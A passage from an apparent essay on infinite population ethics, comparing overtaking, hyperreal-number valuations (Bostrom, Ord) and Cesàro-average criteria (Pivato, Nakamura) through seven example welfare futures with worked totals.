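### The axioms behind the two criteria

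Strong Pareto and finite anonymity do not by themselves require us to add up welfare. The further condition needed, which Basu and Mitra identified in 2007, is that if two futures are identical after some date, adding the same stream of gains and losses to both must not change their ranking. Comparisons then depend only on the differences between the two futures.

To see how this leads to adding up welfare, consider the streams 1, 0 and 0, 1, each followed by the same endless continuation. Finite anonymity makes them equally good. Adding 2 to the first period and 1 to the second in both streams gives 3, 1 and 2, 2, which must therefore be equally good too. The same steps work for any amount and any two periods, so moving welfare between periods never changes a future's value. If two futures have the same continuation, we can then move all their differences into period 1, where strong Pareto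 favours the one with the larger total.

The three conditions together yield a utilitarian ranking. One future is at least as good as another if, at some date, its running total is at least as high and it is at least as good in every later period. Basu and Mitra proved that a ranking satisfies all three conditions exactly when it agrees with this one wherever this one ranks two futures.

The simple ranking cannot compare 0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, ... with 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, ..., because each stream is better in infinitely many periods. But the running total of the first is always ahead, by 0.2 after odd periods and by 0.1 after even ones. Asheim and Tungodden (2004), in *Resolving distributional conflicts between generations*, supplied a condition that extends preferences between truncated futures to the infinite ones. Under the condition for overtaking, one future is better than another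 overall if, for every date from some point on, it is better when we cut both off at that date. A slightly stronger condition, which lets the two be level at some of those dates, gives catching-up.

Someone who cares more about the worst off can replace the condition on adding with Hammond equity, which requires that narrowing the gap between a better-off and a worse-off generation never makes a future worse, even if total welfare falls. The result is leximin, which compares the lowest welfare levels first, then the second lowest, and so on. In an example from Lauwers, one future has 3,001 periods at 0.3 and another has 2,000 periods at 0.2, and both continue at 0.5 forever. The second eventually leads by 0.2 in total, so overtaking ranks it higher, but leximin ranks the first higher because its worst periods are better.

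Overtaking is thus one of several rankings that fit the basic axioms. Crespo and colleagues proved that no social welfare function gives the higher number to the better future in every pair that overtaking ranks, even when welfare in each period can only be 0 or 1.

The intervals in Basu and Mitra's earlier proof show why. The upper stream for 0.45 has one more good period than the lower stream, in period 1, so its running total stays one unit ahead forever. The lower stream for 0.48 catches up with that upper stream in period 36, because of the fraction 5/11, then moves ahead in period 51, because of 6/13, and stays ahead. Overtaking therefore keeps all the intervals apart, which leads to the same contradiction as before without anonymity as a separate assumption. Hyperreal numbers, which include infinite ones, offer a richer scale.

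### The seven futures compared

| Future | Total after 8 periods | After 15 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripling | 328 | 717,445 | 174,339,220 |
| Doubling | 255 | 32,767 | 1,048,575 |
| Delayed doubling | 127 | 16,383 | 524,287 |
| Cubic | 1,296 | 14,400 | 44,100 |
| Steady | 8 | 15 | 20 |
| Early extinction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed doubling | −85 | 10,923 | −349,525 |

The first six rows are in order from best to worst. After seven periods, the tripling future still trails the doubling future, 109 to 127. It passes the doubling future in period 8, 328 to 255, and stays ahead forever, although each of its lives is worth a tenth as much. The cubic future has the highest total after eight periods, but the tripling future passes it in period 11, the doubling future in period 14 and the delayed doubling future in period 15.

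The mixed doubling future is worse than the other three explosive futures. Even after its good generations, its running total is only about a third of the doubling future's and two thirds of the delayed doubling future's. The comparison with the delayed doubling future is the only one among the seven that needs overtaking rather than the simple utilitarian ranking, because the mixed future's good generations are always larger than the delayed future's generations at the same time.

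Neither overtaking nor catching-up can rank the mixed doubling future against early extinction. The mixed doubling future's running totals are 1, −1, 3, −5, 11, −21, ..., while early extinction's stays at 1. From period 2 onwards, the mixed doubling future is behind after even periods and ahead after odd ones, by ever larger amounts. For the same reason, neither criterion can rank it against the steady or cubic futures. That leaves 3 of the 21 pairs unranked.

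One way to fill such gaps is to check the running totals only at regular intervals. Lauwers discusses criteria on which a lead at every kth date is enough, for some fixed k. These rank 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 0, 1, 0, 1, ... as equal, since the totals agree after every second period, and so they remove the advantage that catching-up gives to the earlier start. But with k = 2 they rank early extinction above the mixed doubling future, whose total is below 1 after every even period. If we put one empty period at the start, the totals become 0, 1, −1, 3, −5, 11, .... The total is then at least 1 after every even period, so the ranking reverses. It is strange for the ranking to depend on whether the first good generation lives in an odd or an even period. Leaving the two futures unranked, as overtaking does, seems more reasonable than either answer.

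### The cost of a delay

Delaying a stream by one period lowers its running total at T by the welfare of period T, which now falls after the cut-off. In the doubling future, that is just over half the running total, however large T is. The share approaches two thirds in the tripling future and about 2% for a population that grows by 2% a period. In general, if the population multiplies by g each period, the share approaches 1 − 1/g.

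In the cubic future the lost share is 4T/(T + 1)², which is 33% after 10 periods, 4% after 100 and 0.4% after 1,000. The number of units lost still grows without limit, so the delayed version remains worse, but almost any lasting improvement makes up for the delay. If every life in the delayed cubic future were 1% better, its running total would eventually overtake the original's.

In the doubling future, a 1% improvement would be far too small. Even doubling the value of every life in the delayed version gives 0, 2, 4, 8, ..., whose running total stays one unit behind the original's forever. Under overtaking, the delay is better only if it makes each life more than twice as good. Explosive growth therefore greatly affects how much delay is worth accepting for better odds of survival.

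### Why the growth rate settles the ranking

In the doubling future, generation T contains 2^(T−1) people, one more than all the earlier generations together. Suppose that each life in the first twenty generations were worth −1 instead of 1. All 1,048,575 people in those generations would have lives worse than nothing, and the running total would be −1,048,575. The next generation, at welfare 1, adds 1,048,576 and brings the total to 1. One period later, this future is far ahead of the steady future, in which nobody ever suffers.

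Slower growth has the same effect over longer stretches. If the population grows by 2% a period, the latest generation is only a small part of the total, but the latest 36 generations together eventually outnumber everyone before them.

A stream that starts at a and multiplies by g each period has the running total

a × (g^T − 1) / (g − 1)

If two streams have different growth factors, the ratio of the faster one's total to the slower one's grows in the long run by a fixed percentage each period. The starting level affects only how long the faster one takes to get ahead. If lives in the tripling future are worth a thousandth instead of a tenth, it passes the doubling future in period 19 instead of period 8. If they are worth a billionth, it does so in period 53. Even a small advantage in growth eventually decides the ranking. A population growing by 2% a period, with lives worth 0.1, takes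 about 2,400 periods to pass one growing by 1.9%, with lives worth 1. The quality of life decides the ranking only if the growth rates are the same.

Some economists draw a similar conclusion about growth in income. Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, argues that refusing to discount future well-being strengthens the case for economic growth and for market reforms, even though such reforms sometimes increase suffering at first. According to an essay in the online magazine Cato Unbound, raising annual growth by two percentage points makes income after 55.5 years three times what it would otherwise have been.

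But income can multiply without welfare doing so. If welfare per life has an upper limit and the population is constant, faster growth may only mean that welfare reaches that limit sooner. Suppose welfare rises 1, 2, 3, ... up to 10 on one path and 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 on a faster one, then stays at 10 on both. The faster path gains 20 units in total and nothing more after period 9. If the slower path's limit were 0.01 higher, it would make up that difference after about 2,000 periods. The growth rate is decisive only if total welfare keeps growing without limit.

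### The objection from sacrifice

These results suggest that overtaking would let each generation suffer for the sake of later ones. Koopmans's growth model has this problem, because waiting always lets a larger generation enjoy the savings. Koopmans blamed the growing population rather than the infinite horizon alone, because Ramsey had found a fair solution for an endless future with constant numbers. He later called the problem "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", where the splurge is the period in which people consume what earlier generations saved. Shiell (2005) discusses it under that name in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*.

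To see how overtaking handles this, suppose the population starts at one person and doubles each period, and every life is worth 1 if nobody saves. If people save, each life is worth 0.5 until a chosen period, when the savings are spent and each life is worth 3. Lives are worth 1 again afterwards. Spending the savings in period 5 means a loss of 7.5 units across the 15 people in earlier periods and a gain of 32 across the 16 people then alive, for a net gain of 24.5. Waiting until period 10 raises the net gain to 768.5, and every further delay raises it again. But if society waits forever, every life is worth 0.5, and the running total falls further behind that of a society that never saved with each period. With a constant population, waiting reduces the gain.

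Overtaking ranks saving forever below every other plan, because a future can rank higher than another only if its gains have exceeded its losses by some finite date. But any plan with a splurge is worse than the same plan with a later splurge. A society that always switches to the better plan will therefore keep postponing the splurge and end up saving forever, which is the worst plan.

Shiell would solve this by ruling out paths on which consumption per head ever falls. This excludes the splurge, since consumption has to drop afterwards, and a best path exists even when every person counts equally. On that path, consumption per head rises towards the highest level that the economy can maintain forever. Shiell describes this as a contract in which early generations save and later ones agree not to consume more than that level. Ruling out falls in consumption means giving up the Pareto principle,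 since extra consumption no longer always makes a future better. Shiell also adds a parameter for inequality aversion, which can lighten the burden on early generations.

But the restriction does not affect the tripling future, where welfare per head never falls. If everyone in the doubling future would also exist in the tripling future, each of them has nine tenths less welfare there. The only gain is additional people whose lives are worth 0.1 each. This is an infinite version of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

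Replies to this version usually change how the ranking counts extra people. Kamaga extended overtaking and catching-up to generations of different sizes, with a critical level, the welfare level at which an extra life makes a future neither better nor worse. In the utilitarian version, we subtract the critical level from each person's welfare before adding up the total. If the level is 0.05, the tripling future still passes the doubling future, but in period 9 instead of period 8. If it is 0.2, each life in the tripling future counts as a loss of 0.1, and its running total falls without limit.

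Giving priority to the worst off does not by itself change the ranking. Kamaga's leximin version adds imaginary people at the critical level to the smaller population until both populations are the same size, then compares the worst off. If that level is 0, the imaginary people in the doubling future are worse off than anyone in the tripling future, so the tripling future still ranks higher. If the level is 0.1 or higher, the doubling future ranks higher. But a positive critical level makes it bad to add people whose lives are worth living if their welfare is below that level, and many philosophers find this hard to accept. Whether the ranking favors growth or quality of life therefore depends on a view about population ethics that the overtaking criterion does not provide.

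Arrow's objection to heavy saving by early generations applies even if the population is constant. The usual remedy is discounting, but it can sacrifice far more people. In an example from Lauwers, a society lives off a forest. It can cut trees at a sustainable rate, which gives every generation a welfare of 0.25. Or it can hold back for n generations, which get 0.1 each, then cut at full capacity for the next n, which get 1 each, and leave nothing for anyone afterwards.

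If a planner gives each generation's welfare 0.99 times the weight of the one before, the best plan is to hold back for 79 generations and destroy the forest over the next 79. This leaves nothing for the 159th generation or any after it, but its discounted value is about 21% higher than that of sustainable use. Under overtaking, the sustainable plan is better, because its running total passes the other's in period 348 and stays ahead. Not discounting therefore benefits the latest generations in this case, and also the first 79, whose welfare is 0.25 instead of 0.1.

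## Giving infinite futures infinite numbers

Overtaking ranks the doubling future above the delayed doubling future, but it does not show how much better the doubling future is. The size of the difference matters if, for example, a delay would also make extinction less likely. Crespo and colleagues proved that no assignment of real numbers agrees with overtaking in every case, so real numbers cannot measure this difference. Some economists and philosophers therefore use hyperreal numbers, a larger system that Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s and that contains infinite numbers of many sizes.

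### How hyperreal numbers work

Every endless sequence of real numbers represents a hyperreal number. The sequence 5, 5, 5, ... represents the ordinary number 5. The sequence 1, 2, 3, ... represents an infinite number called ω (omega), and 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... represents an infinitesimal, which is larger than zero but smaller than every positive real number. We add and multiply sequences position by position. Multiplying the last two sequences gives 1, 1, 1, ..., so the infinitesimal is 1/ω.

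Changing finitely many positions makes no difference, so 7, 7, 3, 4, 5, ... is the same hyperreal as 1, 2, 3, ..., namely ω. One hyperreal is larger than another if its sequence is larger at all but finitely many positions. ω is larger than 1,000 because its sequence stays above 1,000 from position 1,001 onwards. The same is true for any real number, so ω is infinite. ω + 1 is larger than ω because its sequence, 2, 3, 4, ..., is larger at every position.

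These rules do not settle every case. The sequences 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 0, 1, 0, 1, ... are each larger than the other at infinitely many positions. Multiplying them position by position gives 0, 0, 0, ..., and in ordinary arithmetic a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. To keep that rule, we have to set one of the two sequences equal to zero, which means choosing whether the odd or the even positions count.

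An ultrafilter settles all such cases at once by classifying some sets of positions as "large". *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020) gives the formal conditions. The set of all positions is large and the empty set is not. Any set that contains a large set is large, and the positions shared by any two large sets form a large set. The collection of large sets must also be as big as these rules permit, so for every set of positions, either that set or the set of remaining positions is large, but not both.

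Constructing the hyperreals requires a free ultrafilter, which counts certain sets of positions as large, including every set that omits only finitely many positions. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree on a large set, and one is larger if it is larger on a large set. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... therefore equals 1 if the set of odd positions is large and 0 if the set of even positions is large, while 0, 1, 0, 1, ... equals 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

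With these decisions made, the hyperreals obey the familiar laws of arithmetic, such as a × b = b × a and a < a + 1. More generally, any true statement about real numbers that uses only basic arithmetic and refers to "all numbers" or "some number" is also true of the hyperreals. Mathematicians call this the transfer principle.

### From a welfare stream to a value

In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) rejected the obvious way to value a welfare stream, which is to treat the stream itself as a hyperreal number. The streams 1, 1, 1, 1, ... and 1, 3, 1, 1, ... differ in only one position, so they would be the same number, even though the second contains two more units of welfare.

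Bostrom used the sequence of running totals instead. The first stream then has the value 1, 2, 3, 4, ..., which is ω, and the second has the value 1, 4, 5, 6, ..., which is ω + 2. A gain in any period raises every later running total by the amount of the gain, so it raises the value by that amount too. The method therefore satisfies strong Pareto, and it satisfies finite anonymity for the same reason that overtaking does.

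Fleurbaey and Michel used ultrafilters in *Intertemporal equity and the extension of the Ramsey criterion* (2003), where one of their welfare functions gave hyperreal values to sums over periods 1 to T. In *Sustainable preferences via nondiscounted, hyperreal intergenerational welfare functions* (2008), Pivato defined such a function for all infinite streams, including exponentially growing ones, whose discounted sums can be infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested this approach to Bostrom in 2004, and in September 2025 he published a general theory of infinite sums and integrals based on it.

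These values do not contradict Basu and Mitra's theorem. Its proof relies on intervals of real numbers always containing a ratio of two whole numbers, but hyperreal intervals need not contain one. For example, no such ratio lies between ω and ω + 1, because all such ratios are finite.

Pivato (2011), in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, proved that a ranking compares futures by a generalized hyperreal sum exactly when it satisfies three conditions. The ranking must satisfy finite anonymity and a weak continuity condition, and periods in which two futures are identical must not affect how they compare. The quantity summed need not be welfare. A version of leximin also qualifies if each welfare level gets a suitable value in a richer number system, so someone who accepts the axioms could still give absolute priority to the worst off.

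### The values of the example futures

We find the value of an example future by replacing T with ω in the formula for its running total. The doubling future's running total is 2^T − 1, so its value is 2^ω − 1.

| Future | Value | Value lost if everything happens one period later |
|---|---|---|
| Tripling | 0.05(3^ω − 1) | 0.1 × 3^(ω−1) |
| Doubling | 2^ω − 1 | 2^(ω−1) |
| Delayed doubling | 2^(ω−1) − 1 | 2^(ω−2) |
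| Cubic | (ω(ω + 1)/2)² | ω³ |
| Steady | ω | 1 |
| Early extinction | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed doubling | (1 − (−2)^ω)/3 | Depends on the ultrafilter |

The doubling future is worth 2^(ω−1) more than the delayed one, an infinite difference, but the ratio of their values is only infinitesimally more than 2. The tripling future is worth about 0.05 × 1.5^ω times as much as the doubling future, so both the difference and the ratio are infinite.

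A delay reduces the cubic future's value by ω³, an infinite amount. But the future's total value is about ω⁴/4, so the proportion lost is about 4/ω, which is infinitesimal.

Some infinite values are much smaller than ω. If welfare is 1 in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 otherwise, the value is about the square root of ω. Freeman Dyson proposed that life could continue forever on finite energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods. Ord notes that such a future might have a value of only about the logarithm of ω.

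### The mixed doubling future

The mixed doubling future's running totals are 1, −1, 3, −5, 11, −21, and so on. If the odd positions are large, only the totals 1, 3, 11, ... matter, and the value is (2^ω + 1)/3, about a third of the doubling future's. If the even positions are large, the value is −(2^ω − 1)/3, and the mixed doubling future is the worst of the seven. The choice of ultrafilter determines whether this future is infinitely good or infinitely bad.

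Nothing in ethics favours the odd positions over the even ones. Settling that question would not be enough, because other streams depend on other sets of positions. In an example from Bostrom, the stream 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, ... has running totals that cycle through 1, −1 and 0. It can be better than, worse than or exactly as good as an empty future, depending on which third of the positions is large. Bostrom noted that a defender could welcome this, since people's intuitions about such cases are also unclear.

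Picking one ultrafilter would give a complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity, but Zame and Lauwers showed that nobody can specify such a ranking explicitly. Ord mentions that all versions of the hyperreals have the same structure if the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets, is true. But the choice of ultrafilter would still be arbitrary, because ω can be odd in one version and even in another.

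A single ultrafilter also has the same problem with delay as checking the totals only at every second period. If the even positions are large, the mixed doubling future is infinitely bad, but adding one empty period at the start makes it infinitely good. Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who counts the choice of ultrafilter among the new problems that Ord's method creates.

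Ord himself accepts only claims that are true on every ultrafilter, which he calls determinately true. The mixed doubling future's value is determinately infinite in size and smaller in size than the doubling future's. One extra unit of welfare in any period would also determinately make the mixed doubling future better by exactly 1. Whether it is better than early extinction is indeterminate.

Ord also suggests averaging over ultrafilters, since intuitively half of them would favour the odd positions. For the mixed doubling future, the average of the two values is 1/3, because the terms containing 2^ω cancel out. Euler summation, a method for assigning finite sums to some divergent series, also gives 1/3 for 1 − 2 + 4 − 8 + .... Delaying the future by a period leaves the average at 1/3, which is a clear improvement on choosing a single ultrafilter. But Ord has not found a satisfactory definition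 of the average. One difficulty is that each ultrafilter has its own version of the hyperreals, so the two values belong to different number systems.

### What numbers add to a ranking

Bostrom wanted numbers mainly because a ranking alone is not enough for decisions under uncertainty. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. We cannot tell from this ranking whether B for certain is better than a gamble between A and C, because the answer depends on how much better A is than B, and B than C.

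Economists often derive such distances from a person's preferences between gambles, using a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. But Bostrom pointed out that this would be circular here, because the theory was supposed to provide a ranking of gambles between infinite futures.

Hyperreal values can be multiplied by probabilities in the usual way. In Bostrom's example, one act is certain to lead to a future worth ω + 2. Another leads to a future worth ω with probability p and to one worth ω + 3 otherwise, so its expected value is ω + 3(1 − p). The second act is better if p is below 1/3.

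The same calculation shows how growth affects the trade-off between delay and survival. Suppose a society can either begin growing now, which leads to the doubling future with probability p and to early extinction otherwise, or wait one period and reach the delayed doubling future for certain. Beginning now has an expected value of p(2^ω − 1) + (1 − p), and waiting has a value of 2^(ω−1) − 1. Beginning now is better if p is at least one half, so a society that counts all lives equally would accept a 50% risk of extinction to avoid a delay of one period.

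Delaying the steady future loses only 1 unit of value, while a one-in-a-million risk of extinction reduces its expected value by about a millionth of ω, which is infinite. Waiting is therefore better if it removes any risk of extinction, however small, unless the risk is infinitesimal. The same is true of the cubic future, because waiting loses only an infinitesimal proportion of its value too.

When futures grow at different rates, even a one-in-a-billion chance of the tripling future, with early extinction otherwise, has a higher expected value than the doubling future for certain. This violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which requires some mixture of the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. Here, every mixture that gives the tripling future a positive real probability is better than the doubling future.

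A commenter on Ord's summary of the paper objected that the continuity axiom is part of the usual justification for maximizing expected value, so someone who drops it needs a new reason to calculate expected values. Ord replied that the axiom is obviously false when some outcomes are infinitely better than others, and that a version with infinitesimal probabilities might replace it. He assumed that using expected values could still be justified after this change, but said that checking this might take some care.

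Assigning numbers to infinite futures does not help if there is no best option. In the earlier example of the postponed splurge, a society that spends its savings in period T gets a value of 2^ω − 1 + 1.5 × 2^(T−1) + 0.5, which rises with T, so there is still no best date for spending them. Pivato found a similar problem in a model with an exponentially growing economy and population. Under some settings of the model, the falling value of extra wealth gave society a reason to favour the present, but others led to what Pivato called a "Paradox of Eternal Deferral".

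### Why stop at ω?

Replacing T with ω means adding up welfare as far as position ω, but Ord concedes that there is no principled reason to stop there. Positions ω − 1 and 2ω also come after every ordinary period. Stopping at ω − 1 lowers the steady future's value by only 1 unit, but it halves the doubling future's value and cuts the tripling future's value to a third. Stopping at 2ω doubles the steady future's value and roughly squares the doubling future's value.

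Ord suggests that the choice may not matter, just as it did not matter which platinum rod defined the metre. That is plausible for two futures that grow at the same rate, because the doubling future is worth about twice as much as the delayed one wherever we stop, so the 50% threshold for accepting a risk of extinction does not change. The comparison is weaker for futures that grow at different rates. Changing the unit of length never changes the ratio of two lengths, but stopping one position earlier reduces the ratio of the tripling future's value to the doubling future's by a third. The ratio is still infinite and the ranking is the same, but the ratio's exact size has no clear meaning.

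The sum also includes positions where no generation lives, a related problem that Ord calls spillover. Every generation has an ordinary finite number, so all of them come before position ω/2, but the sum continues to ω. In the steady future, half of the value comes from positions after ω/2. In the doubling future, more than 99.9% comes from the last ten positions, and all the generations together contribute only an infinitesimal share. It is therefore hard to regard 2^ω − 1 as the combined welfare of the people in that future, though it does describe how the running total grows.

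The value also depends on when people live. Even if each life in the doubling future were worth 0.6 instead of 1, the total would still be higher than in the delayed doubling future. If the same people exist in both, everyone is 40% worse off in the higher-ranked future, whose only advantage is that they live one period earlier.

Ord considers letting a sum that starts one period later also end one period later, so that delay would no longer lower the total. But the value of a whole stream would then no longer equal the value of its first few periods plus the value of the rest. Schmied, in *A personal update on infinite ethics*, defends letting value depend on order. Mathematicians usually treat two infinite collections as equally large if their members can be paired off one to one, and on that measure adding one person to an infinite population doesn't make it larger. Schmied argues that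 anyone who wants the extra person to count has to give up this measure, and should then expect some infinite rearrangements to change a future's value.

The method also assumes that each period's welfare is finite. If every period had welfare ω, the natural total would be ω × ω, or ω². But the stream 1, 3, 5, 7, ... has running totals 1, 4, 9, 16, ..., so its value is also ω², even though its welfare is lower in every period. Ord accepts that the theory needs more work to handle such cases.

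### Asymptotics in disguise?

The hyperreal rankings that hold on every free ultrafilter are exactly those that overtaking gives. If one future's running total is ahead from some date on, the dates at which it is ahead form a large set on every free ultrafilter. If it fails to be ahead at infinitely many dates, those dates form a large set on some free ultrafilter, so the future is not determinately better. The 18 pairs of example futures that overtaking ranks therefore have the same ranking here, and the other 3, which all involve the mixed doubling future, remain unsettled.

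Ord discusses the objection that the method is only "asymptotics in disguise", meaning that it restates facts about how running totals grow. He replies that the same is true of irrational numbers. We could avoid the number π by talking about the areas of polygons with more and more sides, but treating π as a number makes mathematics much easier. He thinks infinite values could be similarly useful, but agrees that overtaking is probably simpler for anyone who only wants a ranking.

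The comparison with π is fair as far as convenience goes, but the polygons' areas converge to one number, whereas the mixed doubling future's running totals do not determine the sign of its value. Choosing an ultrafilter fixes the sign, but the choice is arbitrary.

The expected-value calculations above don't require hyperreals either. To choose between beginning now and waiting, we could multiply each future's running total at T by its probability and compare the expected totals, which are p(2^T − 1) + (1 − p) for beginning now and 2^(T−1) − 1 for waiting. As T grows, the first stays ahead if p is at least one half and falls behind if p is lower, as before. This method works for any gamble with finitely many outcomes. Bostrom was right that a ranking of the futures is not enough for such calculations, but the running totals contain the extra information needed.

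Hyperreal numbers are mainly a better notation for comparing the example futures. They make the size of a difference easy to see and allow ordinary algebra in place of repeated arguments about limits. They also weaken one argument for discounting, because a theory that uses them can give infinite futures values that add up and rise with every gain without counting later welfare for less. They give no independent reason to accept overtaking's verdicts, including its preference for the fastest-growing population, because both methods start from the same running totals.

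## Ranking futures by average welfare

Running totals and hyperreal numbers both rank the tripling future above the doubling future. Comparing average welfare reverses that ranking.

For an endless list u1, u2, u3, ..., we can average the first N entries and see what happens as N grows:

(u1 + u2 + ... + uN) / N

If the result settles at a single number, that number is the list's Cesàro average. It is 1/2 for 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 1/3 for 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ....

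### Periods or people

We can average welfare over periods or over people, and the choice matters when the population grows. The doubling future's average welfare per period is 6.2 after five periods and more than 52,000 after twenty, and it keeps rising. The average per period is infinite for every future whose population and running total both grow fast enough, so we cannot use it to rank these futures against each other.

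Averaging over people means listing everyone once, in order of birth. Everyone in the doubling future has welfare 1, so the average is always 1.

| Future | Average per period | Average per person |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 1 |
| Doubling | Rises without limit | 1 |
| Delayed doubling | Rises without limit | 1 |
| Cubic | Rises without limit | 1 |
| Early extinction | 0 | 1 |
| Tripling | Rises without limit | 0.1 |
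| Mixed doubling | Swings ever more widely | Swings between about −1/3 and 1/3 |

Growth does not affect the second column because we compare the first N people of one future with the first N people of the other. Overtaking instead compares the first T periods, which contain far more people in the tripling future.

The mixed doubling future has no average of either kind. Its average welfare per person is 1 after one generation, −1/3 after two, 3/7 after three, −1/3 after four and 11/31 after five. The latest generation is always more than half of everyone who has lived so far, so the average has the same sign as that generation's welfare.

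An average can also fail to settle when the population is constant. *Population ethics in an infinite universe* (Pivato, 2023) describes a list that begins 0, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1 and continues with four 1s, four −1s, eight 1s and so on. Its average returns to 0 after each run of −1s and rises to slightly more than 1/3 after each run of 1s. This can happen with only one person per period, if good and bad eras keep getting longer.

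### Axioms for the average

Pivato (2020), in *A Characterization of Cesàro Average Utility*, worked out when a ranking of endless lists amounts to comparing averages. There are four axioms, which *Cesàro average utilitarianism in relativistic spacetime* (2023), also by Pivato, restates:

1. Giving the same improvement to a non-negligible share of people makes a future better.
2. The ranking is continuous, under the measure of distance that looks at the largest gap in any one position.
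3. People whose lives are the same in both futures make no difference to the comparison.
4. A rearrangement makes no difference if the share of the first N people that it moves beyond position N shrinks to zero as N grows.

The fourth axiom lies between finite and strong anonymity. Exchanging neighbours (1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on) moves at most one person past any position, so under this axiom it leaves a future's value unchanged. The axiom does not apply to rearranging 1, 0, 1, 0, ... into 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ..., because the share of people with welfare 1 falls from a half to a third, which requires moving at least a sixth of the first N people past position N.

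A ranking satisfies all four axioms exactly when it compares average utility, where utility is some continuous function of the kind of life. Utility need not equal welfare. If it rises more slowly at higher welfare, gains to the worse off count for more. The theorem covers only lists in which each kind of life has a definite long-run share, so it does not cover the mixed doubling future.

Basu and Mitra's impossibility theorem does not apply, because the first axiom is much weaker than strong Pareto. The axiom allows the ranking to treat 2, 1, 1, 1, ... and 1, 1, 1, 1, ... as equally good, since both have an average of 1.

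Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, reaches the same ranking for lists of welfare numbers without the third axiom. According to Nakamura, Pivato had relied on a version of that axiom, as had Li and Wakker (2024). Nakamura instead requires that adding the same amount to the same position in two lists not change how they rank. Combined with finite anonymity, as in the argument for overtaking, this requirement implies that moving welfare between positions never affects the ranking.

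The rest of the argument uses a condition called mean consistency. We cut two lists after N entries and fill each empty tail with the average of the entries before it. If the first modified list is at least as good as the second for every N from some point on, then the first original list must be at least as good as the second. Suppose the first list has an average of 0.6 and the second 0.5. For any large N, we can spread welfare evenly over the first N positions of each modified list, which makes one list constant near 0.6 and the other constant near 0.5. A weak form of Pareto, which applies only when everyone gains by at least some fixed amount, ranks the first higher, and mean consistency extends this ranking to the original lists.

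Nakamura also applies these conditions to lists that have no average, assuming welfare is bounded. If adding any list to both sides of a comparison must leave the ranking unchanged, such a list's value must lie between the lowest and highest levels to which its running average keeps returning. The mixed doubling future's value is then between −1/3 and 1/3, so it ranks below the five futures with an average of 1, but this does not settle whether it is better than the tripling future.

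Nakamura's proof that such values exist for all bounded lists uses the axiom of choice, but some explicit rules meet the weaker conditions. One discounts each person slightly relative to the one before, scales the weights to add up to 1, and then lets the discount rate approach zero. If a list has a Cesàro average, the result approaches that average. For the mixed doubling future, the result keeps oscillating between about −0.0055 and 0.0055. Whether we take the lowest or the highest point of the oscillation, this future ranks below the tripling future, so we can rank all seven futures completely and explicitly if we accept such a weak form of Pareto.

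### Averages over spacetime

People live in different places as well as at different times, so there may be no single order in which they were born. In the 2023 papers, Pivato chooses a central point in spacetime, averages the welfare of everyone within distance r of it, and lets r grow. The centre is arbitrary, so the method is impartial only if every centre gives the same result.

Three conditions guarantee this when welfare is bounded. Each life must fit within some finite distance of the centre, and only finitely many people may live within any given distance. The third condition, subexponential growth, is that for any fixed distance R,

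(number of people within r + R) / (number of people within r) → 1 as r grows

Suppose we move the centre by a distance R. The region within r of the new centre contains everyone within r − R of the old one, and nobody beyond r + R. If growth is subexponential, the people between those two limits become a negligible share of the total as r grows, so including them hardly affects the average. The same reasoning covers a change of reference frame. Observers who move relative to each other measure times and distances differently, but each observer's region contains a smaller region of the other's and lies inside a larger one.

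If we measure distance in periods from the start, the cubic future meets the condition. Extending the cut-off by ten periods raises the number of people counted by 46% at period 100, by 4% at period 1,000 and by 0.4% at period 10,000. The doubling future fails the condition because, however late the cut-off, one more period roughly doubles the number and ten more multiply it by about 1,024. Growth of 2% a period also fails, because each extra period continues to raise the number by about 2%.

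When populations grow exponentially, the average can depend on which place is chosen as the centre. Suppose two planets are three light years apart, and each has a population that doubles every year. Everyone on the first planet has welfare 1 and everyone on the second has welfare 0. A person's distance is the number of years from the start plus the number of light years from the centre. If the centre is on the first planet, any cut-off distance includes three more years of that planet's history than of the other's, and so about eight times as many of its people. The average is then 8/9. If the centre is on the second planet, the average is 1/9. If the populations grew cubically instead, the average would be 1/2 with either centre.

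The doubling future does not have this problem, because everyone in it has the same welfare, so any cut-off gives an average of 1. The ranking of the doubling future above the tripling future therefore holds, even though Pivato's theorem covers neither. But when welfare varies within a fast-growing population, the average can depend on where we start counting.

Independence from the centre has a drawback, which Pivato shows with three worlds. Each has one person at every ninth point on an endless line, and welfare rises along the line.

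| World | Some positions | Welfare there |
|---|---|---|
| A | −9, 0, 9, 18 | −4, 0, 4, 8 |
| B | −12, −3, 6, 15 | −5, −1, 3, 7 |
| C | −15, −6, 3, 12 | −6, −2, 2, 6 |

Counted outwards from point 1, world A's list is 0, 4, −4, 8, ... and world B's is −1, 3, −5, 7, ..., so A is ahead by 1 at every place. From point −2, B is ahead of C by 1 at every place. From point −5, C's list is −2, 2, −6, 6, ... and A's is −4, 0, −8, 4, ..., so C is ahead of A by 2 at every place. Anyone who applies weak Pareto to places in these lists and refuses to favour one centre must rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Pivato gives up weak Pareto. This is easier to accept for someone who, like Pivato, doubts that a person in one world can be "the same person" as someone in another, because then no identifiable individual has to lose.

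Pivato rejects the alternative of dividing total welfare by the region's volume instead of its number of people, because the universe will probably expand forever and spread matter ever thinner. If life needs matter, population density falls to zero, and every future gets a value of zero however good its lives are.

### What an average leaves out

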